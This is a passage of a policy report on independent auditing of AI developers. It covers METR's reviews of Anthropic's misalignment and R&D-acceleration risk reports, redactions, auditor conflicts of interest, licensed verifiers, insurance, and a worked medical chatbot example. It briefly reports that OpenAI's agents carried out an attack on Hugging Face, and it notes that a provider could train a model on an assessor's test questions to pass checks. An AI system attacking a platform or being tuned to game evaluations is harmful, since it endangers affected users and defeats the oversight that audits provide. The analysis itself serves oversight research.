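In August 2026, Anthropic published a *Risk Report* (2026) on the models it had developed up to July. The company judged that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. It had rated this risk "very low" in its previous report, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

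METR published its response, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public one, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or block its publication but did neither. METR made small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but did not change its conclusions.

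METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but for a different reason. METR relied mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The reason a risk is low matters more than METR's agreement with Anthropic that it is low. Good safeguards might still work on the next model, but a risk that is low because a model lacks ability will rise as models improve. A reader who saw only that the two agreed would miss this difference.

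Anthropic had also left some examples out of the public version. These examples led METR to conclude that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders could not have worked this out from the public report.

METR's other reviews of Anthropic came with different terms:

| Date and subject | What METR could see | Limits on publication | METR's verdict |
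|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage by models | Unredacted report, an internal review, written answers and interviews | METR could not publish some of the answers | Risk low |
| 20 October 2026, misalignment | The internal report only | Anthropic could veto or redact, and did neither | Risk probably low, evidence inadequate |
| 5 November 2026, AI speeding up AI research | Internal data and about 15 interviews over 11 weeks | Anthropic could redact, and removed most of the key evidence | Risk low, but a warning threshold plausibly crossed |

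METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows that an outsider can improve a company's case. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor problems, and the final version lists 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had revised its report. METR also checked the redactions and found them justified, which gives readers some assurance about the passages they cannot see.

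The redactions in November 2026 were much more extensive. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers, which is a legitimate concern. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to report that the redactions mattered, but readers have to take those conclusions largely on trust.

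One disclosed detail shows why the private report matters. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private report gave a central estimate of just under two and described a figure above two as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The public statement sounded more certain than the company was, though it was not false.

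### What an evaluator that depends on access can show

These reviews are good evidence that METR does not simply approve whatever Anthropic says, because they reach conclusions that a rating agency trying to keep a customer would be unlikely to write. METR called an important part of the company's case inadequate, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold.

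METR's criticisms of the methods are weaker evidence that it would publish a less favourable verdict. All three verdicts in the table agree with Anthropic that the risk was low. METR may well be right each time, but an evaluator that softened its conclusions to keep its access could also criticise the methods and endorse the result, and readers can't tell the two cases apart from the published reviews. A right of veto makes the record even harder to interpret, because the public might never learn of a review that a company had blocked.

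Anthropic has since loosened its terms. On 15 October 2026 it announced that six METR staff would get nearly the same access as its own risk assessment team, and that it could not veto the publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*). Anthropic can still end the arrangement. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from September 2026, warns that too much company control over evaluators' access, notes or records could also undermine their independence.

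Auditors with more access could still be deceived. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for AI audits. They place the best current practice at the first level, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors can rule out serious deception only at the fourth level, and nobody yet knows how to carry out such an audit. An auditor in the PIP case could have checked the company's story with its silicone supplier, but AI auditors have few outside sources because the company holds nearly all the relevant records.

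A second evaluator with the same access would help, much as back-checks did in Gujarat. In its letter, the Forum asks companies to embed several organisations and let them report where they disagree. But if the companies chose all of them, the selection problem would remain.

METR's work also covers only part of a provider's ecosystem. A finding that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe does not show whether a symptom checker built on it gives safe advice about chest pain.

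### The Coalition for Health AI

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an American non-profit, proposed outside testing for medical AI. Large hospitals and universities lead it, including the Mayo Clinic, Duke and Stanford, but its members also include vendors such as Microsoft and Google. *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (Shah, Halamka and colleagues, 2023) proposes laboratories that would test AI products on hospital data and publish the results. Its authors included several CHAI leaders and two federal health officials.

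CHAI also writes the standards. Its draft *Assurance Reporting Checklist* (2024) is a guide to developing and evaluating AI products against the coalition's own criteria. In 2024 Republican members of Congress objected that the government might hand part of its oversight to a group that included the companies under review. They believed large companies could use the laboratories to keep out smaller rivals.

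Hospitals can have the same conflict of interest as vendors. A hospital that sold its own symptom checker would have a motive to reject a rival's, as an app store owner with a competing app does, and testing the rival's product would also show the hospital how it works. But hospitals have the patient data and doctors needed for realistic tests, and an independent laboratory without them would be of little use.

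The coalition's October 2024 draft certification rules required laboratories to disclose conflicts of interest with developers. Like most of AEF-1's clauses, this requirement informs customers about a conflict without removing it. The plan also lost political support, and in October 2025 Jim O'Neill, then deputy health secretary, told Politico that the coalition did not speak for the government. The dispute was mostly about what the laboratories might do, so it is not evidence of how biased their verdicts would have been.

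### New demand for auditors

California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits mandatory, according to Johnson's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). But no one has settled which outside auditors are independent enough to do them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

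The nearest deadline comes from the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Each company chooses its own auditor, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies also aim to have a committee of independent board members review their compliance by the end of January.

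Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, points out that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai has an interest in the matter, because Schellman sells accredited AI assessments and she recommends accreditation where appropriate, which would favour firms like hers over research groups such as METR. But she describes the gap accurately, and she also warns about firms that help design the controls they later assess, a warning that applies to her own industry too.

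Illinois has gone further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of advanced AI, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The developer must have the audit done, which would normally mean that it picks and pays the auditor. An annual requirement gives auditors a steadier income than a voluntary promise, but it also makes each client worth more, because a developer that keeps the same auditor pays it a fee every year.

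Both measures create a market with very few customers. An auditor that earned equal fees from two of the six companies in the accord would lose half of that income if one of them left. Credit rating agencies were in a similar position. Auditors with other large sources of income could more easily afford to lose a client. But big accounting and consulting firms may also sell other services to AI companies, and the Forum's conditions would rule this out if the business were significant. Licensed verifiers or insurers could change who chooses the auditor, but the accord leaves that choice with the companies.

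## Who could evaluate AI applications, and who would pay

The White House Accord lets each AI company hire its own auditor, but an application such as the symptom checker could also be evaluated by a randomly chosen assessor, a public agency, an insurer or a hospital that wants to buy it. A false approval harms patients first under every arrangement, so the fourth column of the table lists who else it harms.

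| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Who else bears the cost of a false approval | Access | Strongest objection | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider assesses, with liability and spot checks | Provider | Provider | Provider, if someone traces the harm | Everything, including usage logs | Errors that stay hidden cost it nothing | Spot checks and large fines make hiding them risky |
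| Assessor hired by the developer | Application developer | Application developer | Assessor, through lost reputation or a rare lawsuit | Mostly what the developer supplies | Lenient assessors attract customers | Supervisors can inspect assessors and withdraw their licences |
| Assessor drawn by lot | Chance | All developers, through a common fund | Assessor, if a back-check exposes the error | Whatever the law guarantees | The draw ignores expertise | Draw only from qualified specialists |
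| Public body | Government | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | The agency's reputation | Legal power to demand records | Too few experts, and political pressure | It can hire contractors and publish its reasons |
| Licensed private verifiers | The company under review, from a licensed list | The company under review | Verifier, if it loses its licence | Full access under some bills | Verifiers compete for the companies they judge | The state can revoke a lenient verifier's licence |
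| Insurer | Application developer | Application developer, through the premium | Insurer, up to the policy limit | Whatever it demands before selling cover | It pays only for harm that victims can prove | Disclosure rules and clearer liability make more harm provable |
| Buyer, such as a hospital | Buyer | Buyer | Buyer, if its patients sue | The finished product and the buyer's own patient data | Small buyers cannot test, and people at home have no such buyer | Buyers can share tests and publish results |

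### What each arrangement depends on

Liability needs the least work from government. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments from the Institute for Law and AI, argues that liability grows automatically with the risk. Liability also leaves the choice of safeguards to AI companies, which often know the cheapest ones.

But a provider pays only for harm that someone traces, so a regulator would have to look for faults too. Suppose it inspects 5% of approved apps each year and finds the fault in half of the bad ones it inspects. A bad app then has a 2.5% chance of being caught, so a provider that gains €100,000 from approving one will refuse it only if the penalty exceeds €4 million. Few small developers could pay that much, which is a reason to hold the provider liable for what it approves.

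A company that hires its own assessor often controls what the public learns about the assessment. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) show how a company can distort a consultant's work by managing its publication, using the example of an audit that HireVue, a seller of hiring software, commissioned from the consultancy ORCAA.

The reforms that worked in Gujarat included drawing assessors by lot and paying them from a common fund. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a related institution for AI, a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators. Drawing by lot helps less when few assessors qualify. If only four firms can test medical chatbots, each will expect to be assigned the same large developers again and may hope for other work from them. The fund could refuse assessors who take such work.

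Public bodies have no customers to please, but their tests can still overlook important problems. Before 2019, the US standards agency NIST did not measure differences between demographic groups in its regular tests of facial recognition. According to Raji and colleagues, it therefore missed that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times as likely as white men to be misidentified. An outside group, the Algorithmic Justice League, had already exposed the problem in an audit.

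A hospital has good reason to test honestly, because a bad purchase harms its own patients. It also learns how the product works with its own staff, which mattered a lot for Epic's sepsis model. But separate testing duplicates work. If 200 hospitals each spent €30,000 testing the same app, they would spend €6 million, or 150 times the €40,000 that one outside assessment might cost. Sharing results would save most of that money, although each hospital would then prefer to wait for another to test first.

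### Proposals for licensed verifiers

Most of the prominent American proposals favour independent verification organisations. The state would decide what safety outcomes it wants and license competing private bodies to check whether AI companies achieve them. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, which criticises the model, summarises its supporters' argument that legislators understand AI less well than the companies do and that fixed rules go out of date, whereas private verifiers are closer to the technology and have to compete.

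The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls her version regulatory markets. AI companies would have to buy oversight from private regulators, and governments would license those regulators and hold them accountable for safety. She wrote a 2023 paper about the idea with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which would be one of the buyers.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which a company that meets a private body's heightened standard of care would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. Government could authorise many private bodies, which would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. The proposal includes safeguards against bodies competing by lowering their standards. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, a non-profit that turned the proposal into model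 legislation.

Fathom also backed California's SB 813, which offered companies protection from tort liability if they met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state's attorney general. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reported in early September that California had passed the bill, but LawAI writes that it failed this session. Both could be right if the legislature approved the bill and the governor then vetoed it.

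A liability shield makes the conflict of interest worse in one respect, because it gives the certificate a value unrelated to safety. If a company expects to lose €300,000 a year in lawsuits, a certificate that stops them is worth €300,000 a year to it, even if no customer knows about it. The company will pay more for an easy assessment, and victims lose a way to uncover what went wrong. Ball's narrower shield avoids part of this problem, because a patient who follows a symptom checker's bad advice has arguably not misused it and so could still sue.

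The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, would make verification compulsory for the largest AI providers, defined as those that, over the previous three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI. Each would have to retain a licensed verifier and give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The verifier would report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the provider at the same time so that the provider is never the only one to see an unfavourable report.

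The bill deals with leniency mainly through the verifier's licence. A senior Commerce Department official must revoke the licence if models the verifier approved turn out to be too risky, unless the verifier had reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy. That gives verifiers a reason to report every fault they find. But the provider still chooses and pays the verifier, and the verifier would have so few clients that losing one would matter a lot.

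Victims could sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe only if its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury, and a verifier that followed the rules cannot be guilty of wilful misconduct. This immunity probably makes it easier to recruit verifiers, since one lawsuit over a disaster could bankrupt almost any of them. But it also removes the damages that made careless certification unprofitable in the model from the PIP debate, so the verifier's loss L is mostly the value of its licence.

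The bill also requires yearly audits of a somewhat larger group of providers to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Neither the auditor nor the provider may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the results. These rules would stop a provider from rewarding a particular verdict, though it could still decline to hire a strict auditor again.

None of this would apply to the symptom checker. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving weapons, autonomous crime or loss of control. Fatal advice from an app to 60 people in separate conversations would not qualify. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that badly designed outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026)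 page shows that the bill was introduced on 23 July and referred to House committees.

Connecticut already has a law, although its pilot does not start until October 2027. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) lets the state's consumer protection department approve up to five verifiers, for harms that include personal injury and loss of privacy. Each applicant proposes its own definition of acceptable risk and the figures by which to measure it. (The pilot replaces a similar one in Senate Bill 5, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026).)

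A certificate would give a company much weaker protection in Connecticut than under SB 813. The company could show it to the court when someone sues over an injury or property damage, but only for the risks it covers. The company could not use it against the attorney general or a state agency. This weaker protection may encourage honest verification, because a court would give less weight to a certificate from a verifier known to be lenient, whereas complete protection would be equally useful whoever issued the certificate.

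The state must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, about 15 months after it begins. Few injury cases will have reached a verdict by then, so the evaluation may show how many companies took part but not whether the certificates were reliable evidence of safety.

LawAI's main objection to all these schemes is that the AI company would typically choose and pay the verifier. Europe's notified bodies show that a licence and public supervision do not remove that conflict. Raji and colleagues propose an audit oversight board, which could help if it had enough power. Their survey of audits in other industries treats the auditor's independence, access and qualifications, and what happens after the audit, as separate issues. If the board did nothing beyond accrediting auditors, it would improve their qualifications but not their independence. It would also have to assign auditors to companies or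 control their pay to make them independent.

### Whether insurers can price rare harms

LawAI's alternative is to require AI companies to buy liability insurance, so that the insurer risks its own capital on its assessment. An insurer that is too lenient has to pay when a product hurts someone, whereas a lenient notified body still keeps its fee. This is an improvement if insurers can estimate the risk and if careful inspection saves them money.

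An insurer can learn little about rare harms from past claims. Suppose the symptom checker has 1,700 subscribers and none comes to serious harm in the first year. By a common rule of thumb, the true accident rate after n cases without an accident could plausibly still be as high as 3/n, which here is 3 in 1,700. If each accident costs €1 million, the fair annual premium could be anywhere from almost nothing to €1,765 per subscriber, for an app that costs €120 a year. An insurer that covered 500 similar apps and saw no accidents could bring the upper figure below €4.

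That calculation assumes that the apps fail independently, but they don't if they run on the same model. One faulty update could make all 500 give the same dangerous advice in the same week. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that so many businesses depend on a few models that the usual assumption of independent losses no longer holds. It adds that the company that writes standard policies for most American commercial insurers now offers wording to exclude generative AI.

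Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, is more optimistic because insurers can test AI systems directly and cheaply. They could not do that with nuclear reactors, yet they priced the risk of accidents fairly well. By the 1970s insurers expected one serious incident in about 400 years of reactor operation, which proved to be the right order of magnitude. The latest government report at the time had estimated one in 20,000 years. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, though the company did not fund the research.

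The nuclear example shows that insurers can sometimes price a danger with very little data. But reactors change slowly, and Trout agrees that AI's rapid change is a serious difficulty. Even a crude price could help, because a premium that rises with the number of users would make a company pay for expanding a risky product, though it would not reward the company for making the product safer.

If nobody will sell the insurance a law requires, the law becomes a ban. OpenAI and Anthropic already cannot buy enough cover, according to Trout. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends a public database of AI incidents, to supply the missing data, and a federal backstop for catastrophic losses that hit many policies at once. The backstop might persuade insurers to return, but it would also weaken their reason to inspect, since taxpayers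 would cover the worst outcomes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) instead recommends catastrophe bonds, which would give private investors a reason to examine the risk because they would lose money if a specified disaster occurred.

### Whether insurers gain from strict inspection

An insurer gains from an inspection only through the claims it avoids paying. Suppose an inspection costs €20,000 and would reduce the expected harm from the symptom checker from €300,000 to €100,000 a year. The inspection is clearly worth doing for society. But if only 2% of the harm leads to a paid claim, the insurer would save only €4,000 in claims by inspecting, so it skips the inspection. It would break even at 10% and have a strong reason to inspect at 30%. Compulsory insurance ensures that someone can pay a claim, but it doesn't help a family discover that the app gave bad advice.

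Insurers can also save money by making harm harder to prove. According to Trout, some cyber insurers supplied lawyers who kept outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, because the findings could become evidence of negligence. The company learned less about preventing the next attack as a result. Trout proposes disclosure rules and clearer liability, including liability without proof of negligence for certain catastrophes. Such rules would raise the 2% in the example above.

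Insurance creates moral hazard, because an insured developer has less to lose from an accident. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, concludes that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's precautions outweigh this effect. The paper finds that insurance has the most potential to reduce harm from catastrophes that strike people other than the product's users, and much less from small risks and accidents to customers, where market pressure already encourages care.

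The symptom checker falls into the less promising group. Insurance could still help. Market pressure on the checker is weak because patients often cannot tell good medical advice from bad, and Trout lists such gaps in customers' knowledge among the problems that insurers might correct. The argument is strongest, however, for a different kind of accident.

Large companies such as Google and Microsoft already insure themselves through subsidiaries known as captives. If a compulsory insurance scheme accepted captives, a provider could meet the requirement by having its own subsidiary inspect it, which would again be self-assessment. Trout would bar captives and prefers a mutual, an insurer that the AI companies would own together. Each company would have reason to check the others because it would help pay for their accidents. But the companies might also agree to inspect one another leniently,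 or set terms that small rivals could not meet, so a mutual would still need a public supervisor.

### The symptom checker under three arrangements

Suppose the symptom checker sends people with crushing chest pain to hospital but tells one in 50 people with less typical signs of a heart attack, such as jaw pain and nausea, to rest at home. An assessor that tests it only on the classic symptoms will miss the fault.

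If the provider assesses the app, its reviewers can search the logs. Among 2,000 conversations about such symptoms, they would find about 40 dangerous answers, which they could trace to the model and fix for every app at once. No other assessor could do as much. But a manager might decide to approve the app and delay the fix. With a 2.5% chance of discovery and a €1 million penalty, approval would cost the provider €25,000 on average and earn it €100,000.

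An assessor drawn by lot earns the same fee whatever the verdict, so it has little reason to hide the fault, but it may still miss it. If its test includes 50 questions about atypical symptoms and each answer has a 98% chance of being safe, there is a 36% chance that all 50 answers are safe and the fault goes unnoticed. If a back-checker asks 50 different questions, the chance that both miss the fault falls to 13%. Access to the logs would help far more than additional questions.

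A large hospital might try the app for three months while nurses review every answer. If 150 patients had atypical symptoms, the hospital would have about a 5% chance of seeing no dangerous answer. A small clinic with ten such patients would have an 82% chance of missing the fault. The hospital has an honest motive and realistic cases, but refusing to buy the app would protect only its own patients. People who download the app at home may never hear of the trial unless the hospital publishes it.

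### Expertise, cost and products that change

Few people can test advanced AI well, and the work needs expensive computing. Stan reports that OpenAI paid for the $400,000 worth of model access that METR used to investigate an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack. The bill before the US House of Representatives would let verifiers subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists, provided the verifier stays responsible for the whole. It would also require a yearly official report on whether there are enough verifiers and how independent they are.

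An outside assessment takes a much larger share of a small developer's income. With 1,700 subscribers, the maker of the symptom checker keeps about €102,000 a year after paying the store and the provider, so a €40,000 fee would take 39% of it. With 170 subscribers, the fee would be nearly four times what the developer keeps. A common fund spreads the cost. A 2% levy on a store that sells €100 million worth of apps a year would raise €2 million, enough for 50 full assessments. The fund would have to reserve these for the apps that could do the most damage and give the rest a cheaper check.

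An app can also change soon after approval. Connecticut requires verifiers to have procedures for reassessing a model after a material change to its training data, use or setting. The federal bill gives a verifier seven days to report that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. Ball would assess the company instead of the model, because providers adjust their models almost weekly. Such an assessment can show whether the company tests its updates, but not whether a particular update is safe.

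Another difficulty is that the provider can change the symptom checker's model while the developer changes nothing. The provider should therefore have to announce updates, and an assessor could rerun a fixed set of questions after each one. A sharp rise in dangerous answers would trigger a full reassessment. But because the app runs on the provider's servers, the provider could read the questions in its logs and train the model on them, so the assessor would have to keep replacing them.

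An outsider will always know less than the provider about how the model works, but the law can narrow the gap. In the other industries that Raji and colleagues surveyed, every audit system gave the auditor some way to see confidential information. The federal bill does the same for AI and requires verifiers to report any important limits on what they saw. Readers can then tell whether a verifier found no problems or lacked the access to look for them.

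### Separating the evidence from the decision

One organisation could collect the evidence for an assessment by running tests and searching logs, and another could decide whether the product is safe enough. The provider is well equipped to collect the evidence but has a strong financial interest in the decision.

The experiments on auditors and experts support dividing the work this way, because a false measurement is easier to expose than a biased judgement. An outside body should therefore make the judgements, including which questions to ask and how many dangerous answers are too many. It should settle both before seeing any results.

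For the symptom checker, the outside body might write 1,000 questions. The provider would run them, search its logs for similar conversations and hand over everything it found. The outside body would then ask a random 100 of the questions again. If the provider had altered 20 of the 1,000 answers to hide dangerous advice, the sample would include at least one of them about 88% of the time. Because a chatbot can answer the same question differently on different days, the outside body would have to repeat a question several times before accusing the provider of altering the answer.

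This would also cost less than a full outside assessment. A doctor who spent three minutes on each of the 1,000 answers would need 50 hours. At €100 an hour, that is €5,000, an eighth of the fee in the earlier examples. Someone would still have to write the questions and check the logs. A levy could pay the doctor, so that neither the developer nor the provider would be the doctor's client.

The most serious objection is that whoever controls the evidence may be able to determine the decision. European regulators missed the dangerous software on the 737 MAX partly because nobody had told them it was important. The outside body would need the right to search the logs itself, or at least to choose the search terms and draw the sample. Even so, a provider could withhold records that nobody else knows about. Heavy penalties for false or incomplete evidence would help, and they are easier to justify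 than penalties for a mistaken opinion.

A provider with its own symptom checker could also delay submitting evidence about a rival's. A deadline would limit the delay, and the rival should be able to see what the provider submitted. The provider could still remove a dangerous app immediately, because people could die while it waited for an outside decision. It would then have to give the outside body its reasons within a few days, and the outside body could put the app back on sale.
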